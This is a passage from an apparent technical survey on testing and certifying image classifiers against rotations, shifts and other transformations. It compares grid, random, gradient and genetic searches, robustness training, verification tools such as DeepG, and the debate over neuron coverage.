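The paper reports 2.80% in its main results and 8.08% in its comparison of fillings for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 grid test. It doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the ranking of the searches.

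### Why the gradient search did so badly

To find the cause, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few random pictures from each data set against the angle and the horizontal shift. The plots contain many low peaks, where a search that climbs the loss would stop. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the slope is too close to zero to guide the search.

They also marked the angles at which ImageNet classifiers failed on 50 images per model. These angles often fall into several separate ranges, so a hill-climbing search may have to pass through angles where the classifier is correct to reach a failure.

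Low peaks explain the gap between the gradient search and the grid well, but not why the gradient search did no better than one random setting. The search started from a random setting, and a step that raises the loss should rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one, so even a climb to a low peak should have increased the number of failures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was instead almost 2 percentage points higher after the climb than at a random setting. This could be due to steps badly matched to the bumps in the loss, a narrower choice of starting points, or a bug in the program. We can't tell which from the published numbers.

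The gradient was more useful on a CIFAR-10 model trained on tiny adversarial pixel changes. Gradient search lowered that model's accuracy to 33.24%, compared with 58.33% for one random setting, but ten random draws lowered it further, to 19.38%. Training against pixel changes may make the loss smoother and easier to climb. The MNIST results don't fit this explanation, because the gradient search gained less on the model trained this way than on the standard one.

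If a backward pass takes about twice as long as an ordinary run of the model, 200 gradient steps take as long as 600 runs. That is close to the grid's 775 runs and 60 times the computing time of worst-of-10, so a lack of computing time can't explain why the gradient search did worse than ten random draws. But the search may have used that time badly. The paper mentions no restarts, and a single climb explores only the neighbourhood of one starting point.

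A tester could instead use the 600 runs to climb from ten random starting points, taking 20 steps from each. If the tester keeps the worst setting visited, this search does at least as well as worst-of-10 on those starting points. It might still do worse than 600 random draws, which would be the fairest comparison. The experiment shows that one long climb is a poor use of 600 runs, but it doesn't settle whether short climbs from many starting points would beat 600 random draws.

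### How many random draws a tester needs

Suppose a model fails on a picture at a share *p* of the allowed settings. The chance that *k* independent random draws include at least one failure is

chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 20% of the settings fool the model, ten draws have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding one. If only 1% do, the chance is about 10%. For a 95% chance, a tester needs 14 draws when 20% of the settings fool the model, 299 when 1% do, and nearly 3,000 when 0.1% do.

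The share *p* of settings at which a picture fails must vary a lot between pictures. The standard CIFAR-10 model fails at 39% of random settings on average. If every picture had that same share, accuracy after ten draws would be 0.6093¹⁰, or 0.7%, but the measured accuracy was 20.13%. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1.0%, but the measured accuracy was 47.83%. Engstrom and colleagues' counts over the grid also show this variation. Most pictures failed at only a small number of grid points, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more. Ten draws usually find a failure for pictures that fail often, but they can easily miss rarer failures. About 16% of the ImageNet pictures survived ten draws but failed somewhere on the grid.

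Random choice also works well for other transformations with few parameters. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

A grid covers the range more evenly than random draws, but each new parameter multiplies its size. Adding five levels of zoom and five of shear (a slanting distortion) raises the number of settings from 775 to 19,375. Testers with many parameters may therefore prefer a search that uses the results of earlier trials but needs no gradient, such as genetic search.

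A grid of 775 settings can miss failures that occur only in a narrow range of the three parameters. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, compared this grid with a finer one of 10 by 10 shifts and 75 angles, or 7,500 settings. With the finer grid, the measured accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.35% to 68.28%. The largest drop across nine models on three data sets was about 2.5 percentage points, so testing about ten times as many settings found few additional failures.

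There are two reasons to treat this as a lower limit on what the coarse grid misses. The finer grid doesn't contain all the points of the coarser one, so the two together would find somewhat more failures than either alone. All nine models had also trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, and models without such training may have more failures between the grid points, especially on ImageNet, where the standard model still classified 31% of images correctly at every setting on the grid.

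These accuracies were measured on networks from 2017 to 2019 and shouldn't be taken as estimates for later models. The experiment is easy to repeat because a grid over 1,000 photographs takes 775,000 model runs and needs no access to the model's internals.

### Training on random and worst-case rotations

A developer who learns that a classifier fails on rotated pictures will probably add rotated pictures to the training data. Engstrom and colleagues tried this with one random setting per training example. They also tried worst-of-10 training, which draws ten settings for each example and trains only on the one with the highest loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on unaltered pictures and then under the grid.

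| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.31; 26.02 | 92.62; 2.80 | 75.96; 31.42 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 99.53; 95.79 | 90.02; 58.90 | 65.96; 32.90 |
| Worst of ten | 99.48; 97.32 | 91.34; 69.17 | 76.14; 52.76 |

Random augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a great deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it barely improved worst-case accuracy and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points. Worst-of-10 training did better under the grid on all three data sets, and on ImageNet it avoided that loss. It took about six times as long, because each example needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each.

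A model can do very well on random rotations and still have many failures. After random augmentation, the CIFAR-10 model scored 90.92% at a random setting, slightly above its accuracy on unaltered pictures, but only 58.90% under the grid. Testing with the same kind of random rotation used in training will therefore probably make a model look more reliable than it is.

Engstrom and colleagues could raise worst-case accuracy further, without more training, by classifying several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input picture and returning the most common answer. Combined with worst-of-10 training, this voting raised accuracy under the grid to 56.45% on ImageNet and 81.52% on CIFAR-10. On the standard MNIST model, however, it lowered accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%, so it isn't a substitute for training.

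Training on tiny pixel changes didn't help against rotation. Under the grid search, the MNIST model trained this way had 1.20% accuracy, compared with 26.02% for the standard model, and the CIFAR-10 model reached only 6.02%. A model that withstands a gradient search over pixel changes may still fail badly when the image is rotated.

Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for answering differently on a picture *x* and its transformed copy x′:

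training loss = L(θ, x, y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x′))

Here *f* is the model's output, *D* measures how much two outputs differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In some versions the first term uses x′ instead of *x*. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training reached 71.17% accuracy under the grid without the penalty and 77.47% with it. Training on a single random setting with the penalty reached 73.50%, which is higher than worst-of-10 without the penalty and took much less computation. Yang and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best accuracy under the grid on the test pictures, which favours the penalty somewhat, but the penalty helped over a wide range of λ.

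Yang and colleagues also used gradient steps to choose the training rotations. Their gradient search was as weak a test as Engstrom and colleagues had found. One model scored 91.83% on unaltered pictures and 89.87% under the gradient search, but 69.74% under the grid. Gradient steps did work well for choosing training examples. With the penalty, a CIFAR-10 model trained this way scored 78.93% under the grid, compared with 77.47% for worst-of-10, and Yang and colleagues describe the computing times as comparable. Without the penalty, the gradient method scored slightly lower than worst-of-10.

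The gradient search in training took five steps, with a step size of 0.3 degrees. If each step has that fixed length, the search can turn the picture by at most 1.5 degrees from its random start, which is far too little to reach a failure on the other side of the range. It may be enough to find a somewhat harder version of a random rotation, and the random starts cover the whole range over thousands of training steps. In testing, however, a failure that the search misses on a given picture stays hidden.

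Building rotational symmetry into a network did not remove the need to train it on rotated images. Designing a network to handle 90-degree turns exactly does not guarantee that it will handle other angles, such as 17 degrees. One such network scored 93.39% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 16.85% under the grid. Its accuracy under the grid rose to 71.64% when Yang and colleagues added random rotations to its training.

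### Letting each pixel move separately

Two other groups used gradients to find geometric failures. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) measures how large a transformation must be to change a model's answer. The rotated and shifted copies of a picture form a curved surface in the space of all pixel values, and the method measures a transformation's size as distance along that surface. Engstrom and colleagues object that this distance is harder to interpret than degrees and pixels, and that nobody can tell how close the method comes to the smallest transformation that changes the answer without checking every transformation. Any failure the method finds is still real, so its distance is an upper limit on the smallest distance at which the model fails.

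Kanbak and colleagues also retrained models on the transformations they found. Engstrom and colleagues thought this helped less than training on the worst of ten random transformations, and attributed the difference to the difficulty of maximizing the loss with gradients. Later results by Yang and colleagues make this explanation doubtful, since examples chosen by gradient were about as good for training as the worst of ten random ones.

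Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spatially transformed adversarial examples* (2018), gave each pixel its own displacement. Neighbouring pixels must move in similar ways to keep the warp smooth, and the search adjusts all the displacements together until the model makes a mistake. Each pixel has one horizontal and one vertical displacement, so a 32 by 32 picture has 2,048 parameters and a 299 by 299 ImageNet picture has 178,802.

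Such a warp should be easier to climb than a rotation, even though it has far more parameters. Let gᵢ be the input gradient at pixel *i*, and let Hᵢ be the rate at which that pixel's value changes when the program reads it from a point slightly further across. If no displacement may exceed τ, the best small horizontal movements raise the loss by about

all pixels move together: τ · |g₁H₁ + g₂H₂ + …|

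each pixel moves separately: τ · (|g₁H₁| + |g₂H₂| + …)

Suppose four pixels in a row have the products 0.6, −0.1, −0.5 and 0.2, and τ is a tenth of a pixel. Moving them together gains 0.02, because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, while moving them separately gains 0.14. If smoothness ties the first two pixels together and the last two together, the gain is 0.08, four times that of the common shift. The same cancellation makes an equal change of brightness much weaker than separate pixel changes.

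Because each step gains more, the search also needs to move less to change the model's answer. It can stay close to the seed, where the derivative is still accurate, while a rotation search may have to turn the picture by 20 degrees, past many small peaks. Having thousands of parameters probably also helps the search get past low peaks, as it does for separate pixel changes. These are reasons to expect an easier search, but they don't prove that the number of parameters causes the difference. An experiment could test this by dividing a picture into 4, then 16, then 64 regions that move separately and comparing gradient search with random search at each stage.

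The extra freedom that makes the gradient useful also makes the transformation less like the one the tester wanted to check. A small smooth warp usually leaves a car recognisable as a car, so the seed's label still applies. But the warp's exact pattern of bends depends on the model's weights, and hardly any camera movement would produce it.

### Covering the angles between grid points

A grid search can miss failures that occur between the settings it tests. If the tested angles are 2 degrees apart, for example, a model that fails only between −13.4 and −12.6 degrees can pass at every grid point. Certification rules out such failures by proving that the model answers correctly at every setting in a range.

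Trying every setting is a proof if the settings produce finitely many different pictures, as they do when a program rotates by copying the nearest pixel. With interpolation, the picture changes continuously with the angle, so a grid of angles leaves some pictures untested. In an example from the previous section, a pixel's value changed by about 30 levels per degree. Even if no pixel changed faster than that, a picture halfway between two grid angles, one degree from each, could differ from the nearest tested picture by 30 levels per pixel, which is too much to ignore.

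*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader et al., 2019) presented DeepG, a program that calculates bounds on each pixel's value over a whole range of angles. It samples some angles and fits one straight line below the pixel's values at those angles and another above them. Because the true value may cross these lines between samples, DeepG calculates the value's maximum rate of change, uses it to find the largest possible crossing, and moves each line outwards by that amount.

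Their example is a pixel in a handwritten digit that turns by up to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these five points is

1.07 − 0.90 · φ

According to the search, the line rises above the pixel's value by at most 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by the sum of these, 0.10, gives 0.97 − 0.90 · φ, which is below the pixel's value at every angle in the range.

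DeepG passes the limits for all pixels to a verifier, a program that calculates how they spread through the network's layers. The verifier computes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class's lowest score is still higher than all the others, no angle in the range can change the network's answer. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the limits also allow many pictures that no rotation produces. The share of pictures certified this way is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, while testing a grid of angles gives an upper bound.

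Tighter limits let the verifier certify more pictures. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, replaced each straight line with two connected segments. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, they certified 92.9% of the correctly classified digits, compared with DeepG's published 87.8%. More than half of this gain came from a more exact verifier, since straight lines with the same verifier reached 90.8%. The segments helped more when they treated a whole range of rotations at once. For a small convolutional network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the segments raised the certified share of 50 digits from 20% to 48%.

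The simplest way to tighten the limits is to split the range into small intervals and certify each one, but this takes many runs of the program. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) made this practical with Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 86% of MNIST digits with 6-degree intervals and 98% with 1-degree intervals, which was every digit the network classified correctly before rotation. The table compares its results on 100 pictures per data set with those of DeepG and FGV, a fast method, on the same networks.

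| Data set and rotation | Method | Certified | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30 degrees | DeepG | 98% | 210.72 |
| MNIST, up to 30 degrees | Super-DeepG | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10 degrees | DeepG | 65% | 2,389.70 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10 degrees | Super-DeepG | 65% | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10 degrees | FGV | 23% | 44.40 |
| TinyImageNet, up to 5 degrees | Super-DeepG | 18% | 3.73 |

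The CIFAR-10 network classified 74% of the unaltered pictures correctly, so the proof failed for only 9% of all pictures. Super-DeepG certified the same share with fewer samples, taking 1.90 seconds per picture. The comparison of times favors Super-DeepG because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, but Super-DeepG also does much less computation. FGV bounds each operation of the rotation separately, which is quick but gives loose limits. On networks trained to suit it, FGV certified 63.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures in about a second each, roughly the same as Super-DeepG on the same network, and was much faster on MNIST.

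Cohen and colleagues certified one transformation at a time. Engstrom and colleagues' full range for MNIST combines a 60-degree range of rotation with a 6-pixel range of shift along each axis. Dividing it into intervals of 1 degree and 0.2 pixels, the sizes Cohen and colleagues used, would give 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 boxes. At Super-DeepG's speed per interval for rotations or shifts alone, certifying them would take between 6 and 12 minutes for each digit. As with a grid, the number of boxes multiplies with each added parameter, and each box takes more computation than a grid point.

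Li and colleagues certify larger networks by randomized smoothing, which is similar to the voting described above. The smoothed classifier runs the original network on many randomly altered copies of a picture and returns the most probable answer. If one class is clearly the most probable, a small change to the picture can't affect the answer, because the changed picture and the original produce mostly the same altered copies.

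Brightness is a simple case. Suppose the program adds a random offset to all pixels, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a probability of at least *a* and every other class at most *b*, the answer stays the same for any offset smaller than

(σ/2) · (z(a) − z(b))

where z(a) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *a*. With σ = 20 levels, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the guarantee covers offsets of up to about 25.6 levels, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range.

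This works because two brightness offsets in a row equal one larger offset. Rotations don't combine exactly, since each interpolation blurs the picture a little. For rotation, Li and colleagues therefore sample many angles, calculate how much the picture can change between them, and check that the guarantee around each sampled picture covers that change.

Li and colleagues certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet this way for rotations of up to 30 degrees, using a model they had trained for the purpose. The standard ImageNet model of Engstrom and colleagues scored 44.98% on a grid of angles without shifts, but that figure comes with no guarantee for the angles in between. Li and colleagues' guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It also holds only with high probability, because the program estimates each class's probability from random samples.

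## Experiments with guided search that needs no gradient

A guided search uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, whereas random rotations of a photograph are chosen independently of each other. The search tries a transformation, runs the model, scores the outcome, and chooses its next trials by altering the transformations that scored well. It needs no derivative of the transformation or the model, and most scores need only the model's outputs.

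A score that only recorded right and wrong answers would give the search nothing to follow until it had already found a failure. The score must therefore also separate settings at which the model still answers correctly. A classifier computes a number for each class and answers with the class that has the highest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, use these numbers to define a margin score:

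margin = (highest number for a wrong class) − (number for the correct class)

Suppose a classifier scores an upright photograph of a car 5.0 for "car", 4.2 for "boat" and 1.0 for "plane". The margin is 4.2 − 5.0 = −0.8. After a rotation of 10 degrees, the scores are 4.6, 4.4 and 1.0, and the margin is −0.2. The classifier answers "car" both times, but the rotated picture is closer to a failure, so the search would next try angles near 10 degrees. The loss rises from 0.38 to 0.61, so it ranks the two pictures in the same order.

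A guided search without gradients can get stuck at a local optimum, as a gradient search can. Many versions therefore keep several candidates or add random choices.

### DeepTest's search for more neuron coverage

DeepTest tests networks that take a camera picture and return a steering angle. Tian and colleagues gave it seven simple transformations: shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blurring, and changes in contrast and brightness. Each has about ten settings, such as rotations from 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3, or shifts from 10 to 100 pixels. They also simulated rain and fog with Photoshop filters.

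The score is neuron coverage. A unit counts as activated if its output, scaled by the outputs of its layer, exceeds 0.2. DeepTest therefore has to read the outputs of the network's internal units, but it needs no derivatives. Its search keeps a stack of pictures, which at first holds the seeds, and works as follows:

1. Take the top picture off the stack and start an empty queue of successful transformations for it.
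2. Take the first transformation from the queue, or draw one at random if the queue is empty. Draw a second transformation at random, and a random setting for each.
3. Apply both to the picture and run the network.
4. If the new picture raises the coverage reached so far, keep it as a test, add both transformations to the queue and put the new picture on the stack. Otherwise, count a failed try.
5. Return to step 2 until the failed tries reach a preset limit, then take the next picture from the stack.

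This guidance is loose because the queue records which kinds of transformation worked, but not their settings. If a rotation of 12 degrees combined with a blur raises coverage, the search tries rotation again, but at a new random angle and paired with a new random transformation. Each successful picture also goes back on the stack, so its descendants can carry four or six transformations, and the algorithm does not limit how much they differ from the seed.

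Tian and colleagues ran DeepTest on three networks, Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo, that had placed well in a self-driving competition held by Udacity, an online school. Rambo combines three smaller networks. The table shows the share of units activated by 100 seeds, by 7,000 copies with one transformation each, and by the guided search starting from the same seeds.

| Network | Seeds | One transformation, unguided | Guided search |
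|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (image part) | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first network | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second network | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third network | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The guided search reached these figures with only 254 pictures for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo, so a few hundred guided pictures covered more units than 7,000 unguided ones. But it is unclear how much of this came from the guidance, because each unguided picture had one transformation and each guided picture had at least two. Tian and colleagues found that different transformations tend to activate different units, so random pairs of transformations might also have raised coverage. The number 254 also leaves out the pictures that the search tried and threw away. Since the search keeps a picture only if it raises coverage, the kept pictures are bound to look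 efficient.

### How DeepTest counts steering errors

The search never checks whether the steering angle is wrong. That check comes afterwards, with the tolerance λ from the first section. If *a* is the human driver's angle, a′ the network's angle on the transformed picture and MSE its mean squared error on the originals, the rule is

(a − a′)² ≤ λ · MSE

The angles are in units of 25 degrees, the car's maximum, so they run from −1 to 1. Tian and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch. With these values and λ = 5, Rambo's squared error may reach 0.25, an error of 0.5, or 12.5 degrees. Epoch may be wrong by almost 18 degrees. The tolerance grows with a network's ordinary error, so a worse network has to make a larger mistake before it counts.

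With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors:

| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Almost two thirds of these errors come from one network in fog. The totals also depend heavily on λ. Doubling λ to 10 reduces the number of errors from 741 to 63 in rain and from 330 to 3 for simple transformations, but only from 820 to 597 for guided combinations. The guided pictures therefore tend to cause larger errors. This could be because the search finds weak points, or because it combines several transformations.

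The simple transformations also had to pass a filter that the guided combinations did not. Tian and colleagues dropped any setting that changed the network's mean squared error by more than 0.03 from its error on the original pictures. They wanted to exclude large rotations, which may change the correct steering angle. But the filter also excludes any setting that makes the network steer badly on most pictures, which a tester would particularly want to know about. The 330 errors from simple transformations are therefore not a baseline for the 820 from guided search.

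The DeepTest team looked through the reported errors and judged 130 to be false alarms, 46 of them from the guided search. They also retrained Epoch on two thirds of the rain and fog pictures and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The team chose the training pictures at random, so the improvement is evidence for training on rain and fog but not for guided search.

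### The dispute over neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage because code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Almost any picture runs the same lines of the program, so ten random pictures can reach full code coverage. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the test pictures activate, varies more with the pictures. All 10,000 MNIST test images together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three MNIST classifiers.

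Tian and colleagues added evidence that coverage is related to a network's output. In Epoch, pictures with higher coverage tended to have larger steering angles, with a rank correlation of 0.78. In Chauffeur and Rambo, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.11. Even the strong correlation suggests only that different steering angles involve different numbers of units. It doesn't show whether activating new units makes wrong angles more likely, which a tester needs to know to guide a search by coverage.

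*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) argues that coverage is too easy to achieve, citing the experiment in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every unit of a network. That seems to conflict with the 57.7% coverage that Pei and colleagues got from 10,000 digits, but the networks and activation thresholds probably differed. This is a problem in itself, because a tester can change the coverage figure greatly by choosing another threshold. The paper also reports finding unusual failures after coverage had reached 100%, when a search guided by coverage alone would have nothing left to increase.

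Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues questioned neuron coverage in a 2020 paper, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* Wang and colleagues cite it as having refuted the use of neuron coverage. Arif and colleagues, summarizing studies critical of coverage, write that higher coverage does not necessarily lead to more errors found and often makes the test inputs less natural. Naturalness matters especially for semantic testing, because one easy way to activate unused units is to make a picture unlike anything in the training data.

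Supporters of coverage mostly replied by proposing finer measures. One records the range of each unit's output during training, divides it into *k* sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a unit's output ran from 0 to 10 in training and *k* is 5, full coverage requires outputs between 0 and 2, between 2 and 4, and so on, so a handful of pictures can no longer reach 100%. Another measure counts combinations of active units within a layer, and *NPC* (2022) proposes coverage of paths through the network. The argument has continued with *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of a proposal to measure coverage layer by layer. Finer measures make full coverage harder to reach, but they don't by themselves resolve the more serious objection that a test set with higher coverage may not find more failures.

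### Coverage compared with loss

The loss is a more direct guide, because it rises as the model gets closer to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues compared loss and margin scores with neuron coverage and other measures of diversity on four image data sets. Each method used the same kinds of transformations, including rotations, shifts, zooms and blurs. For up to five rounds, it ranked the transformed copies of a picture and kept the top ones to transform again. Loss and margin scores consistently exposed more failures than the diversity measures. The difference was greatest for tiny pixel changes, where the diversity measures' rankings had little in common with the ranking by loss.

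Part of this result follows from the definitions. The margin is positive exactly when the model gives a wrong answer, so a ranking by margin always puts the failures first. A tester who has run the model on every copy already knows which ones failed, so the score is only useful for deciding which of the remaining copies to transform next. Later rounds test this use, and they are the more informative part of the experiment.

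Wang and colleagues also tried to rank the copies without running the model on each one. They computed the input gradient once, at the seed, and used it to estimate every copy's loss to first order. This ranking agreed closely with the ranking by actual loss for tiny pixel changes, but much less closely for rotations, zooms and other visible transformations, which take a picture much further from its seed. Running the model on each copy avoids the problem and takes little time for a few dozen copies.

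Unlike coverage, loss and margin require a correct label. A tester without labels can instead use the model's answer on the seed and look for transformations that change it. Wang and colleagues also tested this version, and loss and margin again did better than the diversity measures. Coverage may still help find varied failures, since a search guided only by loss can return many versions of the same mistake. The comparison counted wrong answers without measuring their variety.

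### Genetic search during training

Sensei uses the loss to guide an evolutionary search over transformation parameters. Gao, Saha and colleagues, in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, published in 2020, built it to choose training examples rather than tests. For each training picture, it keeps a population of candidates, and each candidate is a list of settings such as

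(rotation 1 degree, shift 2 pixels, shear −0.15)

Sensei makes new candidates by mutation, which changes one setting at random, and by crossover, which joins the beginning of one list to the end of another. For example, crossing the list above with (−1, −3, 0.1) after the first entry gives (1, −3, 0.1). Sensei discards candidates outside the allowed ranges. It always applies the settings to the original picture, so transformations can't accumulate over repeated rounds as they can in DeepTest.

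In each epoch (one pass through the training data), Sensei creates ten candidates per picture and runs the current model on all of them. It trains on the candidate with the highest loss and keeps the best candidates as parents for the next epoch. Sensei therefore needs as many model runs as worst-of-10 training. For the traffic-sign models, training took 18.8 minutes on average with Sensei and 18.4 with worst-of-10.

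Gao and colleagues trained 15 models on five data sets of traffic signs, clothing, everyday objects, faces and house numbers. One set of experiments used rotation, shift and shear. The other added zoom, brightness and contrast, and left out the two face models. The table gives the average worst-case accuracy, which Gao and colleagues call robust accuracy.

| Training | Three transformations, 15 models | Six transformations, 13 models |
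|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.84% | 0.51% |
| One random setting | 65.75% | 43.76% |
| Worst-of-10 | 75.33% | 59.38% |
| Sensei | 79.89% | 65.99% |

Sensei did better than worst-of-10 on every model in both settings, by 1.6 to 11.9 percentage points and by 5.5 on average. The gain was larger with six transformations than with three, as one would expect if guidance matters more in a larger space. The consistency across models is good evidence that the genetic search chose better training examples than ten fresh draws did, with about the same amount of computation.

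The other baselines did worse. Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels, had a worst-case accuracy of 1.69% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.70% for Sensei. A third approach trained a model normally, then searched for transformations that fooled it and trained for five more epochs with these added, reaching 43.72%. It kept the same added examples as the model changed, while Sensei searched for new ones in every epoch. On a similar CIFAR-10 model, Sensei reduced the error of worst-of-10 by 23.5%, close to the 21.9% that Yang and colleagues had reported for their penalty on inconsistent answers.

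A faster version of Sensei skips a picture as long as the losses of the picture and its variants stay below 0.001. This cut training time by 25% on average compared with worst-of-10, and worst-case accuracy was still about 3 points higher. Larger populations improved accuracy only slightly. On one traffic-sign model, increasing the population from 10 to 30 raised accuracy from 88.70% to 89.36% but made training take almost three times as long.

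Gao and colleagues also ran Sensei with neuron coverage in place of the loss. Accuracy on traffic signs fell from 88.18% to 85.17%. On the other four data sets, the two versions scored within a percentage point of each other, with coverage slightly ahead on house numbers. Coverage did better than its critics would predict. If it carried no information about which variants are hard, Sensei would have trained on roughly random ones, and random augmentation averaged only about 73% on traffic signs. However, the coverage version took 50% longer to train, so a developer who has labels has little reason to use it.

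These results don't establish how much genetic search would help in testing a finished model. Sensei carries good candidates over from one epoch to the next, while worst-of-10 discards its earlier draws. After 30 epochs, each method has tried about 300 settings per picture, but worst-of-10 trains only on the worst of the latest ten. A tester using random search would keep the worst of all 300, which is usually enough to find a failure that occurs at 1% of the settings. Sensei's advantage in training may therefore be much smaller in testing, at least for transformations with few parameters.

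### Predicting combinations from simpler tests

Three transformations at six levels each, where level 0 means no change, give 216 combinations. One of these changes nothing, 15 apply one transformation, 75 apply two and 125 apply all three. Adding a fourth transformation raises the total to 1,296, of which only 171 apply fewer than three.

Combinatorial interaction testing, a method from ordinary software testing, assumes that most failures depend on only a few conditions occurring together. It picks a small set of tests that includes every pair of levels from different transformations at least once. For three transformations at six levels, 36 tests are enough. The tester tries every pair of levels *i* and *j* for the first two transformations and sets the third to the remainder when *i* + *j* is divided by 6. If the model fails whenever blur is at level 4 and contrast is at level 2, one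 of the 36 tests will reveal it. The tests may miss a failure that also requires a particular level of zoom. Arif and colleagues report that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used two-way combinations like these to test driving models in 2021.

TestifAI, a tool by Arif and colleagues, predicts the results of the larger combinations instead. Transformations interact, so multiplying a model's accuracies under each one does not reliably give its accuracy under all of them. A model that is right on 90% of pictures at one level of contrast, 80% at one level of scaling and 70% at one level of blur would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% with all three applied if the transformations acted independently. The product is also too low for a model that makes mistakes on unaltered pictures, because it counts those mistakes once for each transformation. If a model is right on 82% of pictures and two transformations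 have no effect on it, the product is still 67%.

TestifAI therefore runs the 91 tests with at most two transformations and trains a random forest on the right and wrong answers. The forest takes the transformation levels as input and estimates the probability of a right answer. It predicts the accuracy for the 125 tests with all three transformations. For four transformations, it predicts the accuracy for 1,125 tests from the results of 171.

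Arif and colleagues tested this on four vision tasks and one language task, in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They report an aggregate error of less than 7% and 60 to 80% fewer model calls. Leaving out the 125 larger tests saves 58% of the calls. Most of the remaining saving comes from stopping a test early. TestifAI runs the pictures in batches of 100 and stops when the accuracy has changed by less than half a percentage point over the last three batches. On traffic signs, the two methods together saved 83% of the calls. On the language task, early stopping saved no additional calls.

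Training the forest on small combinations worked better than training it on the same number of tests chosen at random from the whole space. This makes sense if most of the effect of a large combination comes from its individual transformations and their pairs. Predictions were less reliable where all three transformations were at level 3 or above. The forest had no training data from that region, and its estimate of the average accuracy there was off by up to 10.9 percentage points. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest in those data. It will therefore tend to overestimate the model's accuracy where three strong transformations lower it more than any two do.

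TestifAI estimates average robustness, not the worst case. If a model is 90% accurate in each of two tests, its worst-case accuracy over both is 90% if the same pictures fail each time and 80% if different ones do. TestifAI predicts the two accuracies but not which pictures fail. Its results can still help a tester decide where to start a worst-case search, such as strong blur with weak contrast if it predicts low accuracy there.

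### Comparing results from different tools

Published failure counts are a poor basis for choosing between these tools. A tool that tests 10,000 images will probably report more failures than one that tests 1,000, even if its search is no better. DeepTest's published results give the number of guided images it kept but not the number it tested, so readers can't calculate how many model runs each failure took.

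Error counts are also hard to interpret because one seed can produce many failures. DeepTest's guided search found 666 errors for Rambo from only 100 seeds, so Rambo could have failed on nearly every seed or repeatedly on a few. Worst-case accuracy avoids this problem by counting each seed once, but it falls as the tester tries more settings. Gao and colleagues define it over a fixed set of transformations but don't give the set's size, so their percentages are hard to compare with those from Engstrom and colleagues' grid of 775 settings.

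Which transformations are allowed, and how strong they can be, can easily matter more than the search method. DeepTest brightens pictures by up to 100 levels, while Sensei brightens them by up to 32. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models with both three and six transformations, and the accuracy of worst-of-10 training fell from 75.1% with three to 59.4% with six. That drop of almost 16 points is more than twice the average gain from replacing worst-of-10 with Sensei.

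The choice of model can have an even larger effect. With random augmentation and three transformations, the four CIFAR-10 models in the Sensei experiments scored between 47.5% and 73.3%. On the same four models, Sensei gained between 3.0 and 6.1 points over worst-of-10. If one team had tested Sensei on the weakest of these models and another had tested random augmentation on the strongest, random augmentation would have looked better by about 7 points.

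## Experiments with differentiable renderers and generative models

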